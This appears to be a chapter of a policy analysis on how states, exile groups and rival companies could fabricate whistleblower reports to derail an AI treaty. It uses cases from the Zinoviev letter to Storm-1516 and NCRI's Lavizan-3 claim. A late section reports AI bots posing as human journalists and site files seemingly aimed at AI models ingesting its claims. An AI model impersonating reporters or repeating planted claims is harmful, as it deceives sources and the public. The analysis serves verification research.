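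The case is an imperfect comparison. There was no supposed whistleblower, and the UAE was one of the four boycotting states rather than a bystander. The quotations may also have been a pretext. The neighbours had accused Qatar in 2013 of supporting terrorism and sheltering their dissidents, and Qatar took little action on the steps it promised in a 2014 agreement. The false quotations therefore appeared to confirm a complaint about non-compliance that the accusers already had.

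The Qatar case exposes a weakness in the previous section's payoff model, which assumes that the fabricator gains nothing once the report is refuted. Qatar denied the report within an hour, but this made no difference because the governments deciding what to do either didn't believe the denial or didn't want to. Whether a refutation protects a treaty therefore depends mainly on whether the other power accepts it, which is unlikely if it comes only from the accused.

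### Storm-1516 and its staged whistleblowers

Researchers use the name Storm-1516 for a Russian operation that invents scandals and often presents them through supposed insiders. A May 2025 report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, analysed 77 Storm-1516 information operations between August 2023, the earliest known date of activity, and 5 March 2025. VIGINUM concluded that the main objective seems to be to discredit the Ukrainian government, most likely so that Western countries suspend their aid. That aim is similar to a treaty spoiler's, since Russia is outside the relationship between Ukraine and its supporters and wants the supporters to stop trusting Ukraine.

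*Fake news flooding Europe*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Microsoft's analysts described the method in three stages. A fake whistleblower or journalist first releases a video on a channel created for the purpose. Covertly managed websites then repeat the story, and pro-Russian figures spread it further. The "whistleblowers" are sometimes amateur actors, and some of the videos are deepfakes. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* found that the accounts sharing the stories include fake people and real pro-Russian influencers.

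The operation has grown since the French report. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that a Bloomberg investigation identified more than 190 fabricated stories, one of which JD Vance, now the US vice-president, repeated. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* reports that Microsoft counted more than 1,000 AI-generated videos made for the network in the first three months of 2026. The two figures are not comparable because one story can have many videos.

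Volume matters because the operator needs only a few successes. If each fake had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of being repeated by a senior politician, 77 attempts would give a 79% chance of at least one success. EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* points out that politicians who repeat the stories may do so unwittingly or opportunistically. These counts of views and repetitions don't show that the stories changed any decision, such as leading a government to reduce its aid to Ukraine.

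Individual stories can be exposed within hours. The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026) describes a fake news site that used a Le Parisien reporter's name and photograph to accuse Emmanuel Macron of links to Jeffrey Epstein. NewsGuard, a company that investigates disinformation, messaged the reporter at 1.22am on 5 February. The site was offline later that day, but the story had already had more than a million views.

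Working out who runs the operation has taken much longer. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* came out on 6 May 2025, about 21 months after the first known activity. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) lists several attributions. Microsoft considers Storm-1516 a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation known for online influence campaigns. The US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise for directing and subsidising disinformation about candidates in the 2024 US election, and VIGINUM noted that the Center may be responsible for Storm-1516's content. The Economist reports that VIGINUM attributes the campaign to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Each account could be true of a different layer of the same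 operation.

### Techniques from Russian campaigns about arms control

Russia's statements about arms control treaties show how false accusations work when the subject is technical, but they don't explain why an outsider would lie, because Russia was a party to those treaties. According to a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS that examines three campaigns, their effect on policy is hard to measure.

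The first campaign concerned the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. When the United States raised concerns about a new Russian missile, Russia first denied that the missile existed, then said that it complied with the treaty, and meanwhile accused the United States of violating the treaty. The United States had intelligence on the missile but didn't want to reveal its sources, and it gave no concrete public explanation until November 2018, about five years after first raising the matter. During that time, Russia could offer more detail than the United States, even though the United States was telling the truth. A treaty body that relied on secret intelligence to refute a forged report would have the same difficulty.

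Russia based its claims about biological weapons in Ukraine on the fact that the US Defense Department funds research at several Ukrainian laboratories. That research is for medical countermeasures and biosafety, not weapons. China repeated the concerns in joint statements with Russia, and American commentators spread the story in the United States. Russia also called for a formal consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention. The meeting opened in August 2022 and closed in September without a formal conclusion.

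After the chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons took almost a year to publish its final report. During that time, Russian and Syrian accounts spread contradictory theories. In October 2019, WikiLeaks published documents from two "whistleblowers" who disputed the official findings. An independent investigation concluded that they had misrepresented their connections to the organisation and its Douma team, and had deliberately breached confidentiality. CSIS doesn't show that they invented their technical doubts, so they may have been sincere, and a state can benefit from a dissenting insider it hasn't recruited or paid.

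### What to expect from an outside state

An outside state that wanted to wreck a US-China agreement would have good reason to prepare two versions of its accusation. A staged video could convince the public and those politicians who already distrust the deal. Convincing officials with access to satellite images would take a more careful fabrication, probably a file about a real and lawful data centre with invented details about what runs inside it. The state would probably release either version through an intermediary.

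The best time for a third state to release a fabricated report may be before ratification. Until a treaty is in force there is no rule to break, so the report would claim that one side is hiding capacity to use later. That is a weaker charge than a violation, but no inspector yet has the right to visit the site and disprove it. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of 100 could block it. Disrupting a review conference would be harder, because by then the treaty body can point to its inspection record. Even then, an unresolved dispute could make a new accusation more believable, as it did in the Gulf.

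Investigators can expose some parts of a fake faster than others. They can identify a cloned website or an actor within hours. Disproving the underlying allegation can take longer, since showing that the engineer in a video doesn't exist doesn't show that the warehouse it describes is empty. Identifying the author usually takes longest. In the Qatari case, the denial came after 45 minutes, the rupture after 12 days, and the Washington Post's report naming the UAE after 53 days. NATO's framework for attributing Russian influence operations combines technical, behavioural and contextual evidence, but even a careful inquiry can fail to identify who was responsible. When VIGINUM investigated an operation targeting France's municipal elections in March 2026, it saw possible similarities with the activity of Blackcore, a private Israeli influence company, but could not trace who had ordered the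 operation, according to IRIS (2026).

Slow attribution can also help a state that is cheating. A government with a cluster hidden in a warehouse could dismiss an honest engineer's report as a foreign forgery, and showing that no foreign state was involved might take months. Inspecting the warehouse would settle the matter sooner.

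## Exile and opposition groups that want an agreement to fail

Exiles often know a closed country better than foreign governments do. They have relatives and former colleagues in its ministries and factories, and a frightened engineer may trust them more than a treaty hotline. Some also oppose any agreement that treats the government they fled as respectable, or that gives it money and time. Exile groups could therefore send a treaty body some of its most reliable tips and some of its least reliable.

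In 1924, while Britain was considering a treaty with the Soviet Union, a letter appeared under a Soviet leader's name. Historians agree that it was forged, and Russian exiles are the most likely culprits. In 2015, while Iran was negotiating limits on its nuclear programme, an Iranian exile group announced that it had found a secret nuclear plant. Nobody has shown that the group knew its claim was wrong.

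### The Zinoviev letter, 1924

Ramsay MacDonald, Britain's first Labour prime minister, recognised the Soviet Union in February 1924. In August his government negotiated an agreement to open up trade and lend the Soviets money in return for a settlement of Russia's prewar debts. Parliament still had to ratify it, but Labour had no majority and the Conservatives strongly opposed the deal.

The letter was dated 15 September and bore the name of Grigory Zinoviev, head of the Communist International (Comintern), which directed communist parties abroad for the Soviet Union. According to The Spectator's *Fraud and forgery*, it urged British communists to stir up revolt in the armed forces and among munitions workers while publicly supporting the treaty and the loan. It also predicted that closer relations would help bring revolution to Britain. In a 1921 trade agreement that was still in force,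 Britain and the Soviet Union had promised to refrain from hostile propaganda against each other, so the letter, if genuine, could have counted as evidence of a breach. The letter also suggested that Moscow wanted the new treaty for a hostile purpose, which would make that treaty look dangerous even if the Soviets kept every clause.

The Riga station of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) sent a translated copy of the letter to London on 2 October. It arrived on 9 October, the day after MacDonald's government lost a vote he had treated as a matter of confidence, and the Foreign Office received it on 10 October. On 24 October the Foreign Office protested about it to the Soviet envoy, which made the letter look officially confirmed. The Daily Mail printed it the next day, four days before the general election.

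These dates suggest that the forger and the people who leaked the letter had different aims. The letter opens with the news that Parliament will soon consider the treaty, and the copy left Riga before MacDonald had called an election. The forger was therefore probably thinking of ratification, but whoever gave the letter to the press could choose the moment that would hurt Labour most. The Independent's *The truth about Churchill's spy chief and the Zinoviev Letter* reports that the MI6 officer Desmond Morton was the first to receive it, from an agent in Riga. Gill Bennett, the Foreign Office's former chief historian, doubts that Morton believed it was genuine, although he treated it as if it was. An investigator who looked only for people with a stake in the election might have found the leakers but not the forger.

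### The errors and the verdicts

Zinoviev denied writing the letter almost at once. On 26 October the Trades Union Congress received a telegram in which, according to the University of Warwick's *Russia and the British voter*, he condemned a crude forgery and an "election manoeuvre". In a longer denial dated 27 October, he listed three mistakes. The heading named the "Third Communist International", but the organisation's official title did not include "Third". The signature incorrectly called him chairman of the Presidium. He had also been on holiday in Kislovodsk on 15 September, so he could not have signed an official letter that day.

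A newspaper reprint in Papers Past's *The Zinoviev Letter* does have the heading that Zinoviev objected to. But none of the three errors he listed is strong evidence by itself. London had only a translated copy, and a careless translator could have changed a heading or a title. The holiday was Zinoviev's own alibi, and an office can issue a letter while its head is away. Most British voters never saw his list, since the Communist Party's magazine didn't publish it in English until December.

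Bennett had better evidence when she investigated the letter for the Foreign Office in the late 1990s, because she could use the MI5 and MI6 archives and Comintern files in Moscow. She found that the letter resembled what Zinoviev wrote at other times, but that he and the Soviet government were more restrained about propaganda in Britain during the treaty talks. Her report, *A most extraordinary and mysterious business* (FCDO Historians, 1999), also reprints a memorandum that Zinoviev signed in March 1924, which calls for a mass communist party in Britain. Police found it at the British party's headquarters in 1925, and a copy in the Comintern's own files suggests that it is authentic, so the forger only had to imitate letters that the Comintern really sent.

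Two cabinet committees examined the letter after the election, as The National Archives' *Cabinet committee statement on the authenticity of the Zinoviev letter* records. MacDonald's committee met on 4 November and could not reach a conclusion. The new Conservative government then appointed its own committee, chaired by the foreign secretary, which judged the letter genuine. Its members' party had just benefited from the letter, so they had little reason to search hard for a forger. On 21 November the government cancelled the unratified agreement. At about the same time, MI5 decided that the letter was a forgery but did not tell the rest of the government.

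Nearly 75 years later, Bennett still found it "impossible to say who wrote the Zinoviev Letter". Her best guess was that intelligence circles among the White Russians, exiles who opposed the Bolsheviks, ordered it from forgers in Berlin or the Baltic states, most likely in Riga. In 1967, three Sunday Times journalists had attributed it to two members of a monarchist exile group in Berlin, partly because one member's widow said she had watched the forgery. But she also said the request had come from "a person in authority in London". If she was right, the exiles forged the letter to serve the aim of someone in Britain. *Did the notorious Zinoviev letter ever exist* (2018), The Spectator's review of Bennett's later book, adds that many forgeries were in circulation at the time, some sponsored by the Soviet regime and others sold by fraudsters to any newspaper or intelligence service that would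 pay.

### How much the letter changed

The Labour government had lost its vote in the Commons two days before the Foreign Office received the letter, so the letter didn't bring it down. Labour's supporters didn't desert the party either. *Zinoviev Letter*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that the party's vote grew by a million from the previous year, though it also ran candidates in 87 more constituencies.

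In the 1924 general election, Labour lost 40 seats and the Liberals lost 118. The Conservatives gained 155, giving them 413 of the 615 seats in the House of Commons. They could have won 105 fewer and still had a majority, so the Zinoviev letter decided who governed only if it produced more than two-thirds of their gains. It may have frightened some Liberal voters into voting Conservative, but the Liberal vote was already collapsing.

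The letter probably made even less difference to the treaty. The Conservatives had opposed ratification before the letter became known, and would almost certainly have dropped the agreement after winning. The letter gave them a justification, much as the false quotations gave Qatar's neighbours one in 2017. The damage may have come later. A 1967 British study argued that the letter hardened attitudes towards Moscow just as the Soviets were becoming more open to diplomacy. For years Labour supporters blamed the letter for their defeat, and the historian A. J. P. Taylor thought this had delayed reforms the party needed.

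### The claim about Lavizan-3, 2015

The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) is an exile coalition whose main member is the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), a group that the United States listed as a terrorist organisation until 2012. The NCRI held a press conference in Washington on 24 February 2015, while Iran and six world powers were trying to reach a political agreement on Iran's nuclear programme by 31 March. The American and Iranian foreign ministers had just met in Geneva.

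The NCRI said that Iran had been enriching uranium since 2008 at Lavizan-3, a hidden site in north-eastern Tehran, using advanced centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in bombs. Fox News reported the group's description of a lift that went down several storeys to a 650-foot tunnel, which led to four parallel halls as much as 164 feet below the surface. The group said workers had dug the site between 2004 and 2008, and it had a smuggled photograph of a thick, lead-lined door that it said kept radiation in. The building above belonged to Matiran, a company that made passports and identity cards.

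The NCRI's US representative said that Washington must make further talks "conditional" on an immediate inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and that any delay would let Iran destroy the evidence. The demand was clever because a refusal would look like guilt, and the NCRI could blame any delay if inspectors found nothing. It also gave negotiators a new issue to settle with five weeks left.

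The claim reached Congress within a day. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that the site was on a US list of facilities but "has not been revealed yet as a nuclear facility", according to The Washington Times (2015). He said the negotiators would have to resolve the matter and that a final deal could be at risk if the allegation proved true.

### How outsiders checked the site

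Phillip Baxter, then a doctoral student, and Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, examined the claim using mostly free sources. Baxter's *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* (2015) found that the ground where the halls were supposed to be had not changed since 2004. Iran built its underground plant at Natanz by digging a large pit, building the halls inside it and covering them with earth. Lewis wrote in *Overview*, the opening chapter of a 2016 report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, that Google Earth had seven images of the Tehran site from the years of the supposed construction and that none showed such work.

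Workers could in principle have dug the halls through the lift shaft without opening a pit, but they would still have had to remove the rock. If the tunnel was four metres wide and four metres high, it alone would have produced about 3,200 cubic metres of rock, or more than 300 lorry loads at ten cubic metres each.

Baxter also found no electrical substation or high-voltage lines to power the centrifuges. Warm air from an underground hall's vents would melt the snow around them, but the winter images showed no bare patches. He saw no entrance through which lorries could carry cylinders of uranium gas into the halls. He also saw no vehicles on the grounds in more than a dozen images over ten years. This is weak evidence, because cars did visit the site and so few images would miss most of the traffic at any building.

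Some of these checks depend on what kind of facility the NCRI meant. It alleged both enrichment and research, and a small test hall would need less power and fewer deliveries than a production plant. Baxter conceded that truck access would be a different matter for an experimental facility. Lewis, in *Computer Aided Modeling*, addressed the smaller version of the claim by comparing the four narrow halls with three-dimensional models of known centrifuge plants. The halls appeared too small even for a research facility, because the equipment that feeds gas into the machines and withdraws it needs so much space.

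Lewis then found a European contractor who had visited the site and uploaded GPS records of his journeys to OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-built map. Lewis dates the trip to February 2013 in *Civil Data*, though the report's opening chapter puts it in 2014. The NCRI had described a restricted military zone, but the contractor went by car from his hotel straight into the site, and the timestamps show no long stop at a checkpoint. He told Lewis by email that the site made identity documents and regularly received foreign contractors. Lewis used the man's social media accounts to confirm his identity and that he worked in the identity document industry. Two foreign delegations had also toured the site, in October 2011 and April 2013.

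A visitor can't see what is behind a locked basement door, so the contractor's account is stronger evidence against the alleged military zone than against the alleged underground halls. Still, a government with a secret enrichment plant would be unlikely to bring foreigners into the building above it every few months. Lewis concluded only that the site "probably does not house" a secret centrifuge facility.

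### The photograph of the door

The door was implausible because an enrichment hall doesn't need lead shielding. Uranium mainly gives off alpha particles, which a couple of sheets of paper can stop. Photographs of Natanz show ordinary doors.

Within about 30 hours of the press conference, a website pointed out that the same picture was on the site of GMP, an Iranian company that makes vault doors. In a reply that the blogger warpony2310 (2015) reposted as *Iran regime's hysteric reaction to NCRI*, the NCRI said that its sources had supplied the image long before GMP put it online, and that it showed one of the Lavizan-3 doors in the factory before delivery. The group gave many details of the order, including the price of about $30,000 per door and the Land Rover that had moved the doors through the tunnel. It also quoted a GMP booklet that listed nuclear facilities among the uses for the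 company's products.

The reply doesn't prove much. The group argued that it must have had the picture first because it had been investigating the site for several years, but that doesn't show when it got the picture. A dated original file might have shown this. The booklet shows that GMP hoped to sell doors to nuclear sites, not that it sold any to this one. Nobody outside Iran could check the Land Rover.

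Lewis, in *Commercial Satellite Imagery*, traced the photograph to a GMP warehouse outside Tehran by matching its background with other company pictures and satellite images. The full image shows windows, so the door could not have been underground when it was photographed. The file's metadata (information that cameras and software store with a picture) was consistent with GMP's promotional photographs. Lewis therefore concluded with high confidence that the door was neither installed at the site nor waiting for delivery there. The conclusion that it was not installed is stronger, because a company can photograph a door for its catalogue and then sell it.

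### The NCRI's record

The group already had a reputation when it held the 2015 press conference, because in August 2002 it had announced that Iran had undeclared nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak, and both were real. The IAEA quickly wrote to Iran about the Natanz allegation, which the Institute for Science and International Security says "turned out to be true". Reporters covering Lavizan-3 repeated this history. The Washington Times (2015), for example, said the group's earlier claims had exposed both facilities. At Kerry's hearing, Congressman Brad Sherman said the MEK "sometimes gives us accurate information".

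Lewis disputes that the group discovered anything in 2002. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), he cites the journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported that US analysts had suspected both sites for about a year and had given the IAEA their coordinates in mid-2002, before the press conference. The NCRI described Natanz, an enrichment plant, as a fuel production plant. Lewis believes that someone leaked American findings to the group, which passed them on with mistakes. The timeline supports his view that Washington knew first, but it doesn't show where the NCRI got its information, and the group might also have had its own sources. Either way, the press conference made Natanz a public issue.

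The dispute over whether the group found Natanz itself affects how far its next claim should be trusted, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a well-connected group is right about a secret site half the time and a poorly connected one 5% of the time, and that investigators start with no idea which kind this group is. If the group found Natanz itself, that success makes it about 91% likely to be well connected. Even after two later claims have failed, its next one would still have a 38% chance of being true. If someone else gave it the information about Natanz, investigators learn nothing from the success about the group's own sources, and after the same two failures its next claim would have only a 15% chance. A group with one famous success can therefore be wrong several times before people stop listening to it, and has good reason to insist that the success was its own.

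The group's later record is mixed. In 2003 it named another Tehran site, Lavizan-Shian, which the IAEA cited in a May 2025 report on undeclared nuclear material, according to Iran International's *Exiled opposition group says Iran hid nuclear weapons hub in desert* (2025). In July 2013, weeks after Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency, the group announced a secret nuclear site under a mountain near the town of Damavand. It cited 50 sources and said that Rouhani had played a "key role", according to The Iran Primer's *Secret Nuclear Facility*. Hibbs, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), noted that the group hadn't identified any specific nuclear purpose for the site. He thought it might be getting information from people connected to foreign intelligence agencies that were looking for such sites. In June 2025, days before a planned sixth round of US-Iranian talks, the group alleged a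 nuclear weapons programme across at least six sites in Semnan province, a claim that nobody had independently verified when it was published.

Iran's government dismisses the group's reports as lies. By the NCRI's account, President Rouhani and a senior colleague called the Lavizan-3 announcement a "big lie" the day before the press conference, so their denial could not have been a response to the evidence.

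### False, or knowingly false

The Zinoviev letter meets the strict definition of a fabricated report, because someone had to write it and sign another man's name. Bennett could establish this without identifying the forger. The people who later handled the letter are harder to judge, since some officials may have believed it was real.

The evidence makes a hidden enrichment plant at Lavizan-3 very unlikely, but no inspector has reported looking for one, and nothing public shows what the NCRI's leaders believed. An informant in Iran may have sold them a false story. Someone may have seen a delivery of heavy doors, which a company that prints passports might well buy for its vault, and wrongly concluded that they were for an enrichment plant. A foreign service might have passed on a poor lead, or Iranian agents might have planted the claim to discredit the group. The NCRI might also have invented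 it.

The strongest evidence of deliberate deception concerns the photograph. The caption described "one of the shielding doors at Lavizan-3 installed at an underground hall", and Baxter took it to be a picture from inside the tunnel. The NCRI later said that it had chosen not to show the full picture, to protect its sources, so someone in the group had seen the uncropped image and probably the windows in it. The group's defence is that the caption meant only that workers installed the door later, and it can be read that way. But the presentation led people to think that a source had photographed the hall, and the group corrected this only after someone had found the picture elsewhere. This suggests that the group used a real photograph misleadingly, but it doesn't prove that the group thought the halls were imaginary.

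### What the two accusations have in common

Both accusations attached a doubtful claim to something real. The Comintern did send inflammatory letters, and Matiran did have a guarded building in Tehran. Real names help an accusation survive a quick check, because a reporter who looks up the company will find it, but they also help investigators. In the payoff model, the exile group faced a 5% chance of refutation each week, on the assumption that outsiders can't get into a closed country. But Lavizan-3 had an address, and by early March Baxter had compiled a list of objections without leaving the United States.

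The NCRI's claim and the forged letter of 1924 also both reached the public through the press shortly before a political decision. The NCRI chose its own date and made an explicit demand, while the forger depended on others to publish the letter and asked for nothing. The Foreign Office's protest gave the letter credibility, as exposing Natanz had done for the NCRI. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and the NCRI's repeated use of this method may reflect the habits of one organisation.

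These features also can't separate a false report from a true one. The same group announced the Natanz site at a press conference in 2002, and that report, which was true, also named real places. Iran had dug two enormous holes at Natanz, but no one could find any at Matiran.

The 2015 claim doesn't seem to have harmed the NCRI much. Reporters still covered an NCRI press conference ten years later, which suggests that a refuted accusation hurts an exile group less than the group's dependence on a host government would imply. Negotiators continued the talks and reached a framework agreement in early April. Lewis gives some of the credit to open-source research, including his own column in Foreign Policy, and says the story faded almost immediately after the column. This may be too much credit, because Kerry's remarks suggest that US officials already had their own information about the site.

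Lewis's comparison with Kumchang-ri shows what might have happened otherwise. In 1998, someone leaked to The New York Times that US intelligence analysts suspected North Korea of building a secret nuclear plant there, in breach of a 1994 agreement. The Clinton administration spent months negotiating access, and the inspectors found a site that suited neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant. By then the administration was running out of time to negotiate the missile deal it wanted to add to the agreement.

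If an exile group accused a lawful data centre of breaking an AI treaty, the case would be closer to Kumchang-ri than to Lavizan-3. Satellite images would tend to support the accusation, because the building would have a substation, large cooling units and regular deliveries whether or not it was breaking the rules. A contractor who had been inside could confirm that the chips were there but probably not what they were computing. The accusation would only have to be wrong about the software, which satellite images cannot show.

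## Rival AI companies that want a competitor inspected or delayed

A company that falsely accuses a competitor of breaking an AI treaty would usually need the treaty to keep working, because otherwise no one would inspect the competitor. It could gain even if investigators reject the accusation, because inspectors who search a data centre may halt a training run, see how the owner arranges its chips and worry its investors.

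### How a competitor's costs become a company's profit

Economists call this *raising rivals' costs*. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) contains the first formal model. Predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until a competitor goes bankrupt, is expensive and fails if the competitor survives. A company that raises a competitor's costs can profit at once, because a competitor with higher costs tends to sell less and charge more. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) points out that the competitor doesn't have to leave the market and that the attacker doesn't necessarily need market power in the classical sense.

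In this invented example, two companies, A and B, sell the same AI service. The price is 100 minus the total number of units sold, and each unit costs 10 to supply. Each company chooses the output that maximizes its profit, given what the other sells. Complaints to inspectors raise the target's cost per unit to 16.

| | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither complains | 40 | 900 | 900 |
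| Only A complains | 42 | 1,024 | 676 |
| Both complain | 44 | 784 | 784 |

Each company does better by complaining, whatever the other does, but if both complain, both earn less than if neither had. Companies that expect to compete for many years may hold back for that reason. A would also gain if its complaints led to stricter inspections for everyone, as long as its own unit cost rose by less than half as much as B's. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, trace the idea to a 1968 article by Oliver Williamson, who described how a mining company could use higher wages across its industry to hurt competitors that depended more on labour.

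Most of this theory concerns variable costs, which rise with every unit sold. Constant monitoring might raise these, but a single inspection is closer to a fixed cost, the kind that Hviid and Olczak study. A company that has already paid for an inspection has no reason to raise its prices afterwards, so a single complaint would benefit the accuser mainly by delaying the competitor. If a five-day search postpones a launch worth $20 million a day to the competitor, and a quarter of that money goes to the accuser instead, the accuser gains $25 million. A complaint that costs $1 million to prepare is then worth sending whenever the chance of an inspection is above 4%, even if the accuser is certain that the inspectors will find nothing.

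### Domestic and foreign rivals

An American company that accuses another American company would normally complain to a US agency, which could investigate under national law without telling China. The accused company could sue its accuser in US courts, and the dispute would probably remain a domestic commercial one. But if the accuser used the treaty body's reporting line, both governments would see the report, and China could cite it as evidence that the United States was breaking the agreement.

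An American company's accusation against a Chinese rival would be a dispute between states from the start. The company would have to persuade the US government to request an inspection, and the government might then present the allegation as its own intelligence, which would hide the company's role. A Chinese company could use the Chinese government in the same way.

Falsely accusing a foreign competitor is safer for the company than accusing a domestic one, but more dangerous for the treaty. The company is less likely to be sued, and other people suffer most of the harm if the accused government retaliates. A company that wanted a month's delay could help destroy the agreement, which might hurt the company too, because its competitor could then train models without any limits.

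### Petitions against generic drugs

The best measurements of companies using regulators to delay rivals come from the drug industry. Anyone can file a *citizen petition* asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act on a drug, for instance because of a safety problem. Makers of brand-name drugs have used these petitions against generics, the cheaper copies that other companies may sell once patents no longer prevent it. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017) estimates that delaying a generic by a few months can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Sales of the hepatitis C drug Sovaldi, for example, were $7.9 billion in 2014, or nearly $2 billion a quarter.

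Brand-name drug companies filed 68% of all citizen petitions with the FDA between 2001 and 2010, and more than three-quarters of theirs targeted generics. The FDA denied 81% of petitions in that decade, and *Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) found that it denied 92% of petitions against pending generics between 2011 and 2015. But *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* argues that petitions can delay generics despite their low success rate, partly because the FDA has to spend time on them. If a petition costs $1 million (an invented figure) and a delay is worth $200 million, petitioning is profitable when more than one petition in 200 causes a delay.

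The high denial rate is weak evidence of bad faith, because petitioners with no product to protect fail almost as often. George Mason University (2016) describes a study of 1,915 petitions from 2001 to 2013, of which individuals and non-profit organisations filed 346. The FDA denied 178 of those 346, a rate the study gives as 87.3%. That percentage must refer to about 204 petitions, since 178 is only half of 346. If a treaty body took a failed complaint as a sign that a competitor had sent it in bad faith, the likelihood ratio would be about 92 to 87, or 1.05, which is almost no evidence. The ratio is also rough, because the two samples differ in date and subject.

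The timing of the petitions is more revealing. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* found that companies file them late, as a last-ditch effort to hold off competition. Some of this has an innocent explanation, because a company has little reason to question a copy before anyone is close to selling it. But a company that had known about a safety problem for years and raised it only when a competitor was about to enter the market would need to explain the delay.

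The closest parallel in the draft treaty is its approval process for medium-sized training runs. While an application was pending, a competitor could allege that the applicant had hidden chips elsewhere, and officials might feel unable to approve the run until they had checked. A challenge inspection is a looser parallel, because the FDA can deny a petition without an inspection, whereas a treaty body that sends inspectors to test a complaint has already given the accuser most of what it wanted.

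### When a weak complaint counts as a sham

American antitrust law generally protects companies that ask the government to act, even if they do it to hurt a competitor. Lawyers call this the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, and half of the name comes from the mining case that prompted Williamson's article. The exception is for shams. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), a dispute about a copyright lawsuit, the Supreme Court set a test with two parts, which a court applies in order:

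1. The lawsuit must be objectively baseless, so that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win.
2. The company must have meant to harm its competitor through the legal process itself and not through the result.

The second part of the test fits a company that wants an inspection more than a finding. But a court reaches it only after deciding that the complaint had no reasonable basis, so a weak complaint that someone might sincerely have made is protected whatever the motive. A lawyer could probably show that a report about a real warehouse with real deliveries and heavy cooling had a reasonable basis. The Supreme Court left open how far the protection covers fraud, so a company that submitted a forged delivery record would take a much greater legal risk than one that gave a slanted account of true facts.

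Enforcement is also slow. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission sued Shire ViroPharma, alleging that it had made 43 filings with the FDA to delay generic versions of Vancocin, an antibiotic it had sold until 2014. The courts dismissed the case because the conduct had ended years earlier, and no trial decided whether the filings were shams.

### Hired critics, 2011 and 2022

Companies have sometimes hired consultants to damage a competitor's reputation without naming the client. In 2011 Facebook hired the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller to interest journalists in the privacy problems of Social Circle, a Google feature. The firm offered to help a privacy researcher, Christopher Soghoian, write an article about it. He asked who was paying, the firm wouldn't tell him, and he published the emails. The Daily Beast then identified Facebook, which admitted hiring the firm but denied authorising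 a smear campaign.

In March 2022 The Washington Post reported that Meta, Facebook's parent company, was paying Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, to turn the public against TikTok. The firm placed opinion articles and readers' letters in regional newspapers and promoted local news stories about dangerous "challenges" that had supposedly spread on TikTok. Meta replied that every platform should face scrutiny in line with its growing success. One of the promoted stories described a challenge for pupils to slap their teachers, which according to the Post had never existed on TikTok. The Post did not show that Meta or its consultants had invented the story, and they could have believed it.

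### Reporters who do not exist

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, received an interview request from "Michael Chen" of a news site called The Wire by Acutus. He passed it to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, concluded that Chen was almost certainly software. An AI detector flagged 69% of the site's 94 articles as wholly machine-written and 28% as partly machine-written. The site's public code was better evidence, since detectors make mistakes. It included a field for questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask and a button labelled "Generate Story Draft".

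It is less clear who paid for the site. The president of a public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs, had promoted its articles and appeared in one as an expert. Novus lists Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a $125 million political fund financed mainly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore called the links to OpenAI circumstantial. The newsletter Obsolete quotes Leading the Future as saying that a third-party vendor had used the platform without the fund's knowledge and that the fund had ended the contract. This confirms a commercial connection, but not that the fund ordered or knew about the articles. OpenAI says it has no corporate affiliation with the fund and has given it no money.

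Unlike Storm-1516, whose videos show real journalists a fake insider, Acutus used a fake journalist to get comments from real people. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, commented for the site believing that independent journalists ran it. Someone could use the same method on a competitor's employees. An engineer might answer a fake reporter's questions about chip deliveries, and a complaint could then quote her genuine, named statement out of context.

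Another Acutus article criticised John Sherman, an AI safety campaigner, and named the clients of his unrelated video company. The site reported that it had asked each of them whether they knew about his remarks and would continue working with him. Like an inspection, this kind of enquiry can drive away its target's customers whatever the reply.

Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that the site had almost no readers and stopped publishing after it was exposed. But a site meant to give a complaint something to cite doesn't need many readers. Johnston also found files that suggest the site's makers wanted AI models to read it, so its claims could have reached people through chatbots' answers.

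### Paid influencers and a return accusation

Build American AI, a non-profit connected to Leading the Future, paid for a more visible campaign. It paid social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which summarises a WIRED investigation. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* reports that marketing agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video. A sample script had the speaker worry that China would get her children's personal data and take American jobs. One early post carried an advertising label that didn't name the advertiser, and The Insider found that the group's name was added later.

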